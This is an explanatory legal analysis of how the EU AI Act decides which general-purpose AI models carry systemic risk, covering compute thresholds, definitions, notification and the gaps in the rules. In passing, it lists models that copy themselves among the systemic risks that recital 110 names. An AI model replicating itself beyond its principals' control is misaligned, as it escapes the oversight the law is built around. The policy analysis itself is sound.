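# Benchmarks and Indicators in the EU AI Act's Classification of AI Models with Systemic Risk

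## What changes for an AI model when EU law says it carries systemic risk?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Like every EU regulation, it binds companies directly, without needing national laws to put it into effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last starting in August 2028.

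Most of the Act deals with AI systems, which are finished products such as software that sorts job applications or a tool for robot-assisted surgery. A company's obligations depend mainly on what the product is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists four levels of risk, from nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring, down to uses with minimal or no risk.

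Chapter V of the Act instead covers AI models, the trained components on which such products run. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. One model can be used in both a tutoring app and a coding tool, so its purpose is a poor guide to its risks, and the chapter's rules depend on what the model can do. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's calendar, the Parliament and the Council (where the member states' governments sit) added it later.

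Under Chapter V of the AI Act, providers of any general-purpose AI model have basic duties, mostly about documentation. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short, have four more, which concern testing the model and limiting the damage it could do. Under the definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* prints beside those duties, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", roughly those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

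### Which models and companies the rules cover

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The definition doesn't quantify "wide" or "competently", but under the indicative test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if it both took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

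A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, used to train it. If 1,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second without pause, they would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

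The lower figure is only a rule of thumb. A model well above 10^23 FLOP that can only transcribe speech still falls outside Article 3(63), because transcription is one task. The guidelines are not binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under Articles 2 and 3, this applies even if the provider gives the model away or is based outside the EU (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning somebody else's model makes a company a provider only in exceptional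 cases.

### The two sets of duties

Article 53 sets out the basic duties, and Article 55 sets out the extra ones for models with systemic risk. The table leaves out some smaller obligations, such as cooperating with the authorities and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative in the EU.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
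| Technical documentation, for the authorities on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
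| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the open-source exception in the middle column applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights (the numbers set by training) and information on the model's architecture and usage. The exception ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class, so the change is largest for developers of open models, who go from two of the duties in the table to all eight.

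The basic duties also involve some testing, because the technical documentation must cover the model's training and testing process and its evaluation results. Even the provider of an ordinary model must therefore be ready to show the authorities how the model performed.

Providers of systemic-risk models face much heavier requirements. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires them to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". To find and reduce systemic risks, the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it past its refusals. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, release or use.

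These evaluations test for dangers in a model already classified as having systemic risk. The classification itself depends on whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Finding dangers and deciding classification are easy to confuse because a benchmark could be used for either, but a test that is good for one may be bad for the other.

Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's one-page summary, lists the remaining two duties. Providers must monitor, report and address serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

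A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition. That period can start earlier, as soon as the provider knows that the model will meet the condition. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

### Who supervises, and with what

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that may belong in the systemic-risk class.

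The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, has published outside researchers' studies on how to classify models, including *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). These studies inform the Commission but do not necessarily reflect its position.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that explains how providers can meet their duties. A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The Code gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. No such standard exists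 for general-purpose models, and according to the European Parliament note, the Commission had not yet requested one as of October 2026.

### Dates and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and during that first year it expected providers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

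The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €200 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, while a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

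The grounds for a fine include breaking one of the duties, giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, ignoring a measure it has requested, and refusing it access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* the day after the powers took effect.

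The maximum fine is the same for both classes of model, but a systemic-risk classification adds duties that a provider can be fined for breaching. These duties are harder to get right than a copyright policy because reasonable people can disagree about whether a risk assessment was good enough.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

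Nearly all of the Omnibus's 43 amendments to the Act concern AI systems. Because the technical standards were late, it postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It also bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

It replaces a single paragraph in Chapter V, Article 56(6). Previously the Commission could approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act. Now it assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. According to Recital 41, part of the explanatory preamble, formal approval is not strictly necessary because the codes have "limited legal effect".

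The Omnibus kept the 2024 wording of the classification rules in Article 51 (the conditions for entering the class), Article 52 (the procedure) and Annex XIII (the factors the Commission must weigh when it adds a model by its own decision). It also left unchanged Article 101 on fines and the definitions of a general-purpose AI model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission's consolidated text, dated 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* have no such marks.

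The Commission can also revise the classification rules through delegated acts, which are binding measures that amend or supplement parts of a law. This power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can block an individual delegated act, normally within three months.

### A test without a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it might have 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and give one point for every right answer. A model that gets 150 right scores 75%, while blind guessing would score about 25%. Because every model gets the same questions, the scores can be used to rank them.

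Whether that order means anything depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A child who reads no French may fail an arithmetic test written in French despite being able to do the sums. According to recital 111 of the Act, in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

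But the Act names no benchmark to hold to that standard, and it sets no score that would put a model in the class. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are evaluated with technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The same article requires the Commission to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary, though the Act contains no list to supplement. In early 2025 the Commission wrote that it would clarify how models enter the class, drawing on research then under way at the JRC. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the only number in Article 51 is still the 10^25 FLOP presumption.

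## What are "high-impact capabilities"?

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines high-impact capabilities as those which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Whether a model has them therefore depends on how it compares with the most advanced models. The definition gives no number and does not mention harm.

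Two other provisions depend on that comparison. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 51(1) classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides, based on the Annex XIII criteria, have capabilities or impact equivalent to those in point (a).

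The word "impact" in point (b) is puzzling because point (a) describes only capabilities. In a set of answers for companies, the European Commission explains that the power in point (b) exists to capture models whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. Both conditions therefore depend on a comparison with the most advanced models, which the Act doesn't identify.

The lawmakers explain their reasoning in Recital 111, which can help courts interpret the Act's articles but can't override them. It starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model with high-impact capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks. The same recital later requires "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which need not go together. A mathematics benchmark might rank models well by overall ability but be useless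 for identifying which could help somebody make a weapon, while a virology exam might identify those models but rank overall ability poorly. The recital gives no order of priority among the three.

Recital 111 also differs from the definition in Article 3(65) in how it treats reach. Under the definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, even when it is significant because of the model's reach. The recital treats reach as an alternative to having those capabilities. Article 51(1)(a) does not include that alternative, so a model with middling abilities and an enormous number of users can be classified as having systemic risk only by a Commission decision under point (b).

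### What the definition leaves open

"Capabilities" could mean general skills, such as reasoning and coding, or specifically dangerous ones. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) chose general skills in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the JRC. Their proposed test combines scores on well-known academic and programming benchmarks, and they wanted to exclude benchmarks that measure specific failures. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) put more emphasis on danger in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They pointed to the capabilities that the Code of Practice lists as sources of systemic risk, including offensive cyber skills and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On their reading, ordinary text or image generation doesn't qualify. The wording of Article 3(64)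 is compatible with either view.

The definition refers to "recorded" capabilities, but the Act doesn't specify who does the recording. A developer's launch-day score, a university's replication and a test by the AI Office can all differ for the same model, because the result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Recital 111 also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, so the standard for high-impact capabilities could rise without anybody releasing a new model.

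Unreleased models raise a related problem. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A stronger model that a developer uses only for internal research therefore probably doesn't count among "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and the bar for high-impact capabilities stays at the level of released models.

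The number of leading models is open too. The plural suggests more than one, but it could mean two, five or twenty. Hacker and colleagues mentioned the top five in Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from people's votes between pairs of answers, as one possible reading. Hobbhahn and colleagues used a single reference model. Their worked calculation used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but they left the real choice to the enforcement authority, to be made on "legal, policy and risk considerations". They could not set the threshold from the definition alone. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published by Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the Commission keeps broad leeway in deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

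Some of this vagueness is deliberate, or at least normal. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* that lawmakers regulating technology tend to use broad terms to keep the law flexible, and that someone must then translate those terms into something measurable. They worried that each measure captures only part of the original idea, and that developers may then optimise for that part.

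### A model that leads only in coding

Whether a model must match the leaders overall or in just one field matters most for models that are much stronger in some fields than in others. Suppose four general-purpose models take the same four tests, each marked out of 100 (the scores are invented). A, B and C are the acknowledged leaders, and D is a newcomer whose developer concentrated on code.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Languages | Average |
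| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 86 |
| B | 76 | 88 | 90 | 86 | 85 |
| C | 72 | 84 | 82 | 82 | 80 |
| D | 84 | 60 | 64 | 56 | 66 |

D has the best coding score and the worst score in everything else. Whether it has high-impact capabilities depends on how one reads "match or exceed":

| What a model must match | Bar | Models that qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best average among the leaders | 86 | A |
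| The lowest average among the leaders | 80 | A, B, C |
| The leaders' best score in every field | 80, 90, 90, 86 | None |
| The leaders' best score in at least one field | 80, 90, 90 or 86 | A, B, D |

No model qualifies if it must match in every field, because even A falls two points short in science. Requiring a match in just one field admits D but excludes C, although C scores 14 points higher than D on average.

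Averages don't remove the problem, because somebody has to choose the weights. The averages in the table count each field equally. If coding instead counts for 70% and the other fields for 10% each, D scores 76.8 and C scores 75.2. D would then be third, and a regulator who takes the top three as "the most advanced models" would include D and drop C, even though no model has changed.

There are textual arguments on both sides. The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of general-purpose models, and recital 111 requires tests that predict generality, which suggests looking at the whole model. The Commission leans this way. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) equate having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst the 'most advanced models'", which sounds like a status of the whole model.

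The argument for judging capabilities in a single field is that one dangerous capability can be enough to create systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* includes help with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves in its list of possible systemic risks. A model could be outstanding at any one of these and still translate poorly. If D's coding skill also made it the best model for finding and exploiting software flaws, its low languages score would do little to reduce the danger.

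*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this argument to a model much less like a typical chatbot, one that generates proteins. The paper cites recital 110's reference to lower barriers to weapons development as evidence that lawmakers weren't thinking only of models of human language, and concludes that ESM3 meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk. It also concedes that the Act is ambiguous about biological models. The larger obstacle is that a model must be general-purpose before the question of high-impact capabilities arises, and the Commission's guidelines exclude, for example, models that can only play chess or simulate the weather. A model that leads in one field may therefore count as matching the most advanced models, but only if it is also competent in others. D, which has passable scores elsewhere, meets that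 requirement more easily than ESM3.

### The bar moves

The definition has no date in it, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. In paragraph 38 of its guidelines, the Commission says it expects the level that counts as high-impact to change over time "as capabilities increase and risks evolve".

Suppose that a year after the tests above, three new leading models average 95, 94 and 92, and a fifth developer releases a model that averages 86. A also averaged 86 a year earlier, when it was the best model in the world. The new model can do as much as A could, but it does not match the most advanced models of its own time.

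Because the standard is relative and the leading model matches itself, at least one model always has high-impact capabilities, however weak the whole field is. If the definition had applied in 2019, the best general-purpose models of that year would have met it, although their abilities look trivial now.

Hacker and colleagues object to a threshold that moves with the state of the art. A model may lose its classification only because competitors released something better, while its users, its place in other companies' products and its potential for harm stay the same. They argue that it may even become more dangerous, because developers shift their safety work to newer models and patch the old one less often. They also note that when progress slows and many models have similar scores, nobody can say which are "most advanced". They prefer to tie the term either to the models that led when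 the Act entered into force in August 2024 or to a capability level that changes only slightly over time.

They also argue from the structure of the law. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2) stays fixed until somebody amends it. If the standard for "most advanced" moved constantly, a model could pass the threshold and immediately escape the class by showing that it trails the leaders, so the threshold would have no effect.

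This argument is weaker than the one about unchanged risks. Even with a moving bar, the presumption still matters because the provider must notify the Commission and bears the burden of proving that its model trails the most advanced ones. Recital 111 also counts against a fixed reading, since it calls for the compute threshold to change with technology, for example when algorithms become more efficient. That would be odd if the capability level were meant to stay where it was in 2024.

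How often models would drop out is less clear than the objection suggests. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission looks at whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which fixes the date of comparison for that decision. Article 52(5) provides for later reassessment, but only of models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4) using the Annex XIII criteria. Article 52 contains no equivalent procedure for a model that entered through point (a) and later fell behind. So the moving bar clearly affects which new models enter, but its effect on models already in the class is unsettled. A provider could argue that its model no longer meets the condition and that the Commission must keep its published list up to date. The Commission could answer that the Act does not let a model leave the class just because others have overtaken it.

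### Is the definition circular?

The Act's definitions appear circular. It defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as whatever the most advanced models can do. It then classifies a model with those capabilities as a model with systemic risk. These definitions do not specify which abilities are dangerous.

This definition isn't truly circular, because one can rank models without first knowing which have high-impact capabilities. "As tall as the tallest pupils in the school" is also a relative description, but a tape measure works on any pupil. Similarly, Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models without mentioning risk, and anybody can give such models the same test and see which do best. But Article 3(64) doesn't specify how to measure capabilities, and the four-model example shows how much the result depends on the measure chosen.

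The charge is a bigger problem for recital 111. Checking whether a benchmark is a strong predictor of systemic risk requires observing the risk in some other way. An insurer can check whether a driving test predicts accidents because it can count accidents. If systemic risk meant only "the risk that comes with matching the leaders", any benchmark on which the leaders did best would automatically count as a strong predictor.

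The rest of Article 3(65) prevents that, because its conditions on market impact and spread refer to events in the world. Whether the most capable models cause more of those events is then a factual question. The word "since" in Recital 111 presupposes that they do, but the recital gives no evidence.

The word "specific" carries a lot of weight here. Hacker and colleagues considered three meanings:

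- A type of risk might have to be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of a risk might have to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- A risk might only have to come from something that advanced models can do, even if every other model can do it too. Biased or false text would then qualify.

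They would like the law to be as open as the last of these, but they concluded that the Act requires a higher level of risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which can be higher or lower, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities.

Suppose an older model creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a chemical attack that would injure 1,000 people, and a leading model creates a 1% chance of the same attack. The expected number of injuries rises from 1 to 10 a year, and this increase makes the risk specific to the leading model. Now suppose people use either model to make fake sexual images, with 10,000 victims a year in both cases. That is a thousand times the expected injuries from the leading model, but this risk isn't systemic under the Act because it is the same for both models.

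Hacker and colleagues regard this as a conceptual error in the law, and their examples include sexualised images from models well behind the frontier. The reach study published by the Joint Research Centre covers similar cases, such as the effects of a biased model that very many people use, whether or not its capabilities are at the frontier. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk without reference to the leading models, then set separate thresholds for which models are subject to the extra duties. Those thresholds could still use compute or benchmarks, but as an explicit policy choice about where to focus enforcement or how to spare small companies, without implying that other models are safe. This would also remove the apparent circularity.

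### Are the capabilities enough for classification?

A narrower dispute is whether a model whose capabilities clearly match those of the most advanced models is classified as having systemic risk on that basis alone, or must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

The Commission treats high-impact capabilities as decisive for classification. The strongest support for this reading is Article 51(1), under which a model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets "any" of two conditions. Point (a), the capabilities condition, does not mention harm, reach or spread. Under the guidelines, a model joins the class and takes on the extra duties as soon as it meets either condition. Under Recital 111, the capabilities are also sufficient reason to consider that a model presents systemic risks. Hobbhahn and colleagues likewise stated that models with high-impact capabilities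 "are classified" as systemic-risk models, but left open whether their own test would be suitable for classifying them.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classifying a model as having systemic risk, though they concede that the word "any" seems to point the other way. They rely on the purpose of the rules and on reading the articles together. The Act defines systemic risk separately, with requirements that Article 51(1)(a) doesn't repeat, so on the Commission's reading a model could be classified as having systemic risk without meeting that definition. Recital 110 also supports their view, since it lists many influences on risk besides capabilities, including reliability, access to tools and how a provider releases the model.

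They give the example of a leading model whose safeguards almost perfectly prevent it from giving harmful help, and argue that such a model might be among the most advanced yet present no systemic risk. This is a poor example because the Commission's guidelines reject arguments based on existing or planned safeguards, on the ground that the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. Hacker and colleagues reason the same way about weapons risks, writing that safety measures "must be disregarded" because they are the kind of mitigation that Article 55 requires. If classification took safeguards into account, a provider with good safeguards could escape the duty to maintain them.

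Article 52(2) would have been better evidence for their view. In the text the European Commission publishes, a provider whose model meets the condition in point (a) may argue that the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks, because of its specific characteristics, and "therefore should not be classified" as a model with systemic risk. This provision would make no sense if high-impact capabilities were always enough for classification, because it allows for a model that has them but doesn't present systemic risks and so doesn't belong in the class.

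The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general-purpose AI model providers* says a provider can contest a classification by showing either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines recognise both grounds. They state that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks, but that there may be exceptions.

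But Article 52 makes the exception hard to use. The provider must raise and substantiate it, and if it fails to do so, Article 52(3) treats the model as a systemic-risk model. Under *Recital 112* (ai-act-law.eu), a model that meets the applicable threshold for high-impact capabilities is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, and the provider may then show that it exceptionally isn't one. Together, these provisions make high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification unless the provider successfully argues that the model doesn't present systemic risk.

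That reading fits the text better than either side's strongest claim. It explains the "any" in Article 51(1) and still gives Article 3(65) a function. It's also close to what the Commission does in practice, so the two sides still disagree mainly about the burden of proof and timing.

Suppose a model reaches the frontier on 1 March, the provider sends its arguments with the notification on 10 March, and the Commission accepts on 1 September that the model presents no systemic risk. According to the guidelines, the provider has to comply with the extra duties for six months, from 1 March until the Commission informs it of the decision. If systemic risk were a separate condition for entering the class, as Hacker and colleagues believe, the provider would never have had those duties.

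It's also hard to say what argument could succeed once safeguards don't count. The Act gives no example of the "specific characteristics" that could make a frontier model free of systemic risk. A provider might argue that harm couldn't spread at scale because it has very few customers and its contract forbids them from building the model into other products. But Article 3(65) covers risks that "can be" propagated, and a company can quickly rewrite a contract. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer.

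## Why does training compute stand in for a capability test?

Article 51(1) calls for benchmarks to assess whether a model has high-impact capabilities but names none, so a provider can't tell from it whether a new model qualifies. Providers can instead calculate training compute, because Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

### How the number got into the law

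The compute threshold came late in the drafting. The Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 had none and put duties on every "foundation model", roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in a joint paper and proposed codes of conduct. The deal that the Parliament and the Council reached that December put light duties on most providers and heavier ones on providers of a small class of models, so it needed a way to tell which models belonged in that class.

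Much of the research on how to do that came afterwards. According to the editors' note to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), one of the JRC's external studies, the JRC began an internal study of the chapter's technical side after the December deal and concluded that more scientific work was necessary. The JRC then ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, but the editors still saw no clear scientific consensus at the end. In Recital 111, the compute figure is only an "initial threshold".

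The main practical advantage of compute over a benchmark is that developers know it in advance, whereas they can get a benchmark score only once there is a model to test. According to Recital 112, training takes a lot of planning, including reserving computing resources up front, so a provider can tell before training ends whether its model will pass the threshold.

Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The European Commission's guidelines use this reasoning to justify the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, and it also applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges, however, that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

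A compute figure is also probably harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. A provider that wanted to keep its model out of the systemic-risk class could test it with poor prompts and no tools to get a low score. To lower the compute figure, the provider would have to train with less compute or find compute that the rules don't count.

### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which goes well beyond the main training run. The general rule in the guidelines is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

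| Counts | Need not count |
| --- | --- |
| The large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Exploratory research that only taught the staff something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Training the parent model in distillation |
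| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

A model can pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if its pre-training run alone does not. If pre-training takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP, generating synthetic data takes 2 × 10^24 and later training takes 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25.

The most important exception is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Suppose the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the developer spends 10^24 FLOP generating outputs from it and 4 × 10^24 training the smaller model on them. The smaller model's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, although it may perform nearly as well as the larger model on many tasks.

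It is less clear whether the small model is a separate model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops downstream of one large pre-training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make the boundary between models hard to draw. If the small model is a later stage of the parent, it is already in the class. But the exception for the parent's compute would serve no purpose unless some distilled models counted separately.

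Providers may choose how to estimate training compute. One method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method estimates compute from the model's design. For some common language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments in the training text). The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

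The provider's estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in its best judgement. With an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so a careful provider could wrongly conclude that its model is below the threshold. The counting rules, like the rest of the guidelines, are also non-binding. Article 53(5), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, would let the Commission set measurement methods for providers' technical documentation by delegated act.

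### Notifying the Commission before the model exists

The Commission expects a provider to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. A provider that decides on 1 March to do the 100-day run described above must notify by 15 March, even if the run doesn't start until April. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on its 29th day, with more than two months of training left.

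A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, even after release. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a year later plans another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Because the Commission regards the improved version as the same model, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week notification period starts once the developer knows that the total will pass the threshold.

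The notification can be short. It should give the compute estimate to two significant figures, as in "2.3 × 10^25 FLOP", and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations made where precise information wasn't available. According to the European Commission's web page on the guidelines, providers submit it through EU SEND, an online platform for confidential documents. The guidelines call for benchmark results only when a provider contests the presumption by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

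### When another company modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is again based on compute, and is met if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

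If a company modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original's training compute, the law's presumption carries over to the modified version, even if the modification itself used less than 10^25 FLOP. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. But developers often keep their compute figures secret, and a company that can't know or estimate the original's compute must use a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is two thirds lower than the cutoff in this example.

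The Commission measures the compute used to modify a model relative to the compute used to train the original, because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed compute threshold would include companies that make modest changes to large models and miss those that substantially change small ones.

The rule leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose an open model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that adds 3 × 10^24, more than a third of the original compute, is the provider of a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 and must notify. A company that adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 31% of the original compute, also ends up above the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^25, but it isn't a provider under the indicative test. The original developer's own model is still below the threshold, so nobody has to notify. This can happen with any original model trained with between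 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

A larger weakness is that small modifications can have big effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues described two ways to decide whether a modified model counts as new. A regulator can test both versions and compare their abilities or their individual answers, or it can rely on proxies that are easier to measure, such as the compute or data used in the modification. The Commission's one-third rule is a proxy of this kind. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no numerical threshold, which they considered a question of policy and law, and recommended experiments to check how well such proxies predict changes in behaviour.

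One of its examples is a model fine-tuned to be highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. Training the 400-billion-parameter model above on another 10 billion tokens of specialist text would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 0.1% of the original compute, far below a third, regardless of how much the fine-tuning changes the risk.

### The power to add benchmarks

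Article 51(3) requires the Commission to supplement benchmarks, but the Act lists none. It also requires the Commission to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" by delegated act when they fall behind the state of the art, although paragraph 1 lists no thresholds. The guidelines make these gaps less apparent by describing a power to "introduce additional benchmarks and indicators".

The scope of this power is debatable. On a broad reading, the Commission could set a benchmark score above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. On a narrow reading, it could only update the existing thresholds, and the only one is for compute. A provider whose model was classified under a new benchmark threshold might then argue that the Commission had created its own classification test, since the EU treaties leave the essential elements of a law to the legislature. The broad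 reading seems better because Article 51(1)(a) already makes benchmarks part of the test, so a delegated act would only supply the method.

The Commission seems to agree. In footnote 6 of the guidelines, it states that only two things can trigger the presumption, and with it the duty to notify, unless a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks. One is passing the compute threshold, and the other is modifying a model that has high-impact capabilities by more than the one-third rule allows. (The footnote gives the wrong references for both and apparently means Article 51(2) and paragraph 63.)

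The Commission's reading is narrower than Article 52(1), which ties notification to the capability condition itself. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could equal the leading models on every benchmark. Under Article 51(1)(a), it would belong in the systemic-risk class and its provider would have the extra duties. Yet on the Commission's reading, the provider would not have to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still identify the model on its own and designate it.

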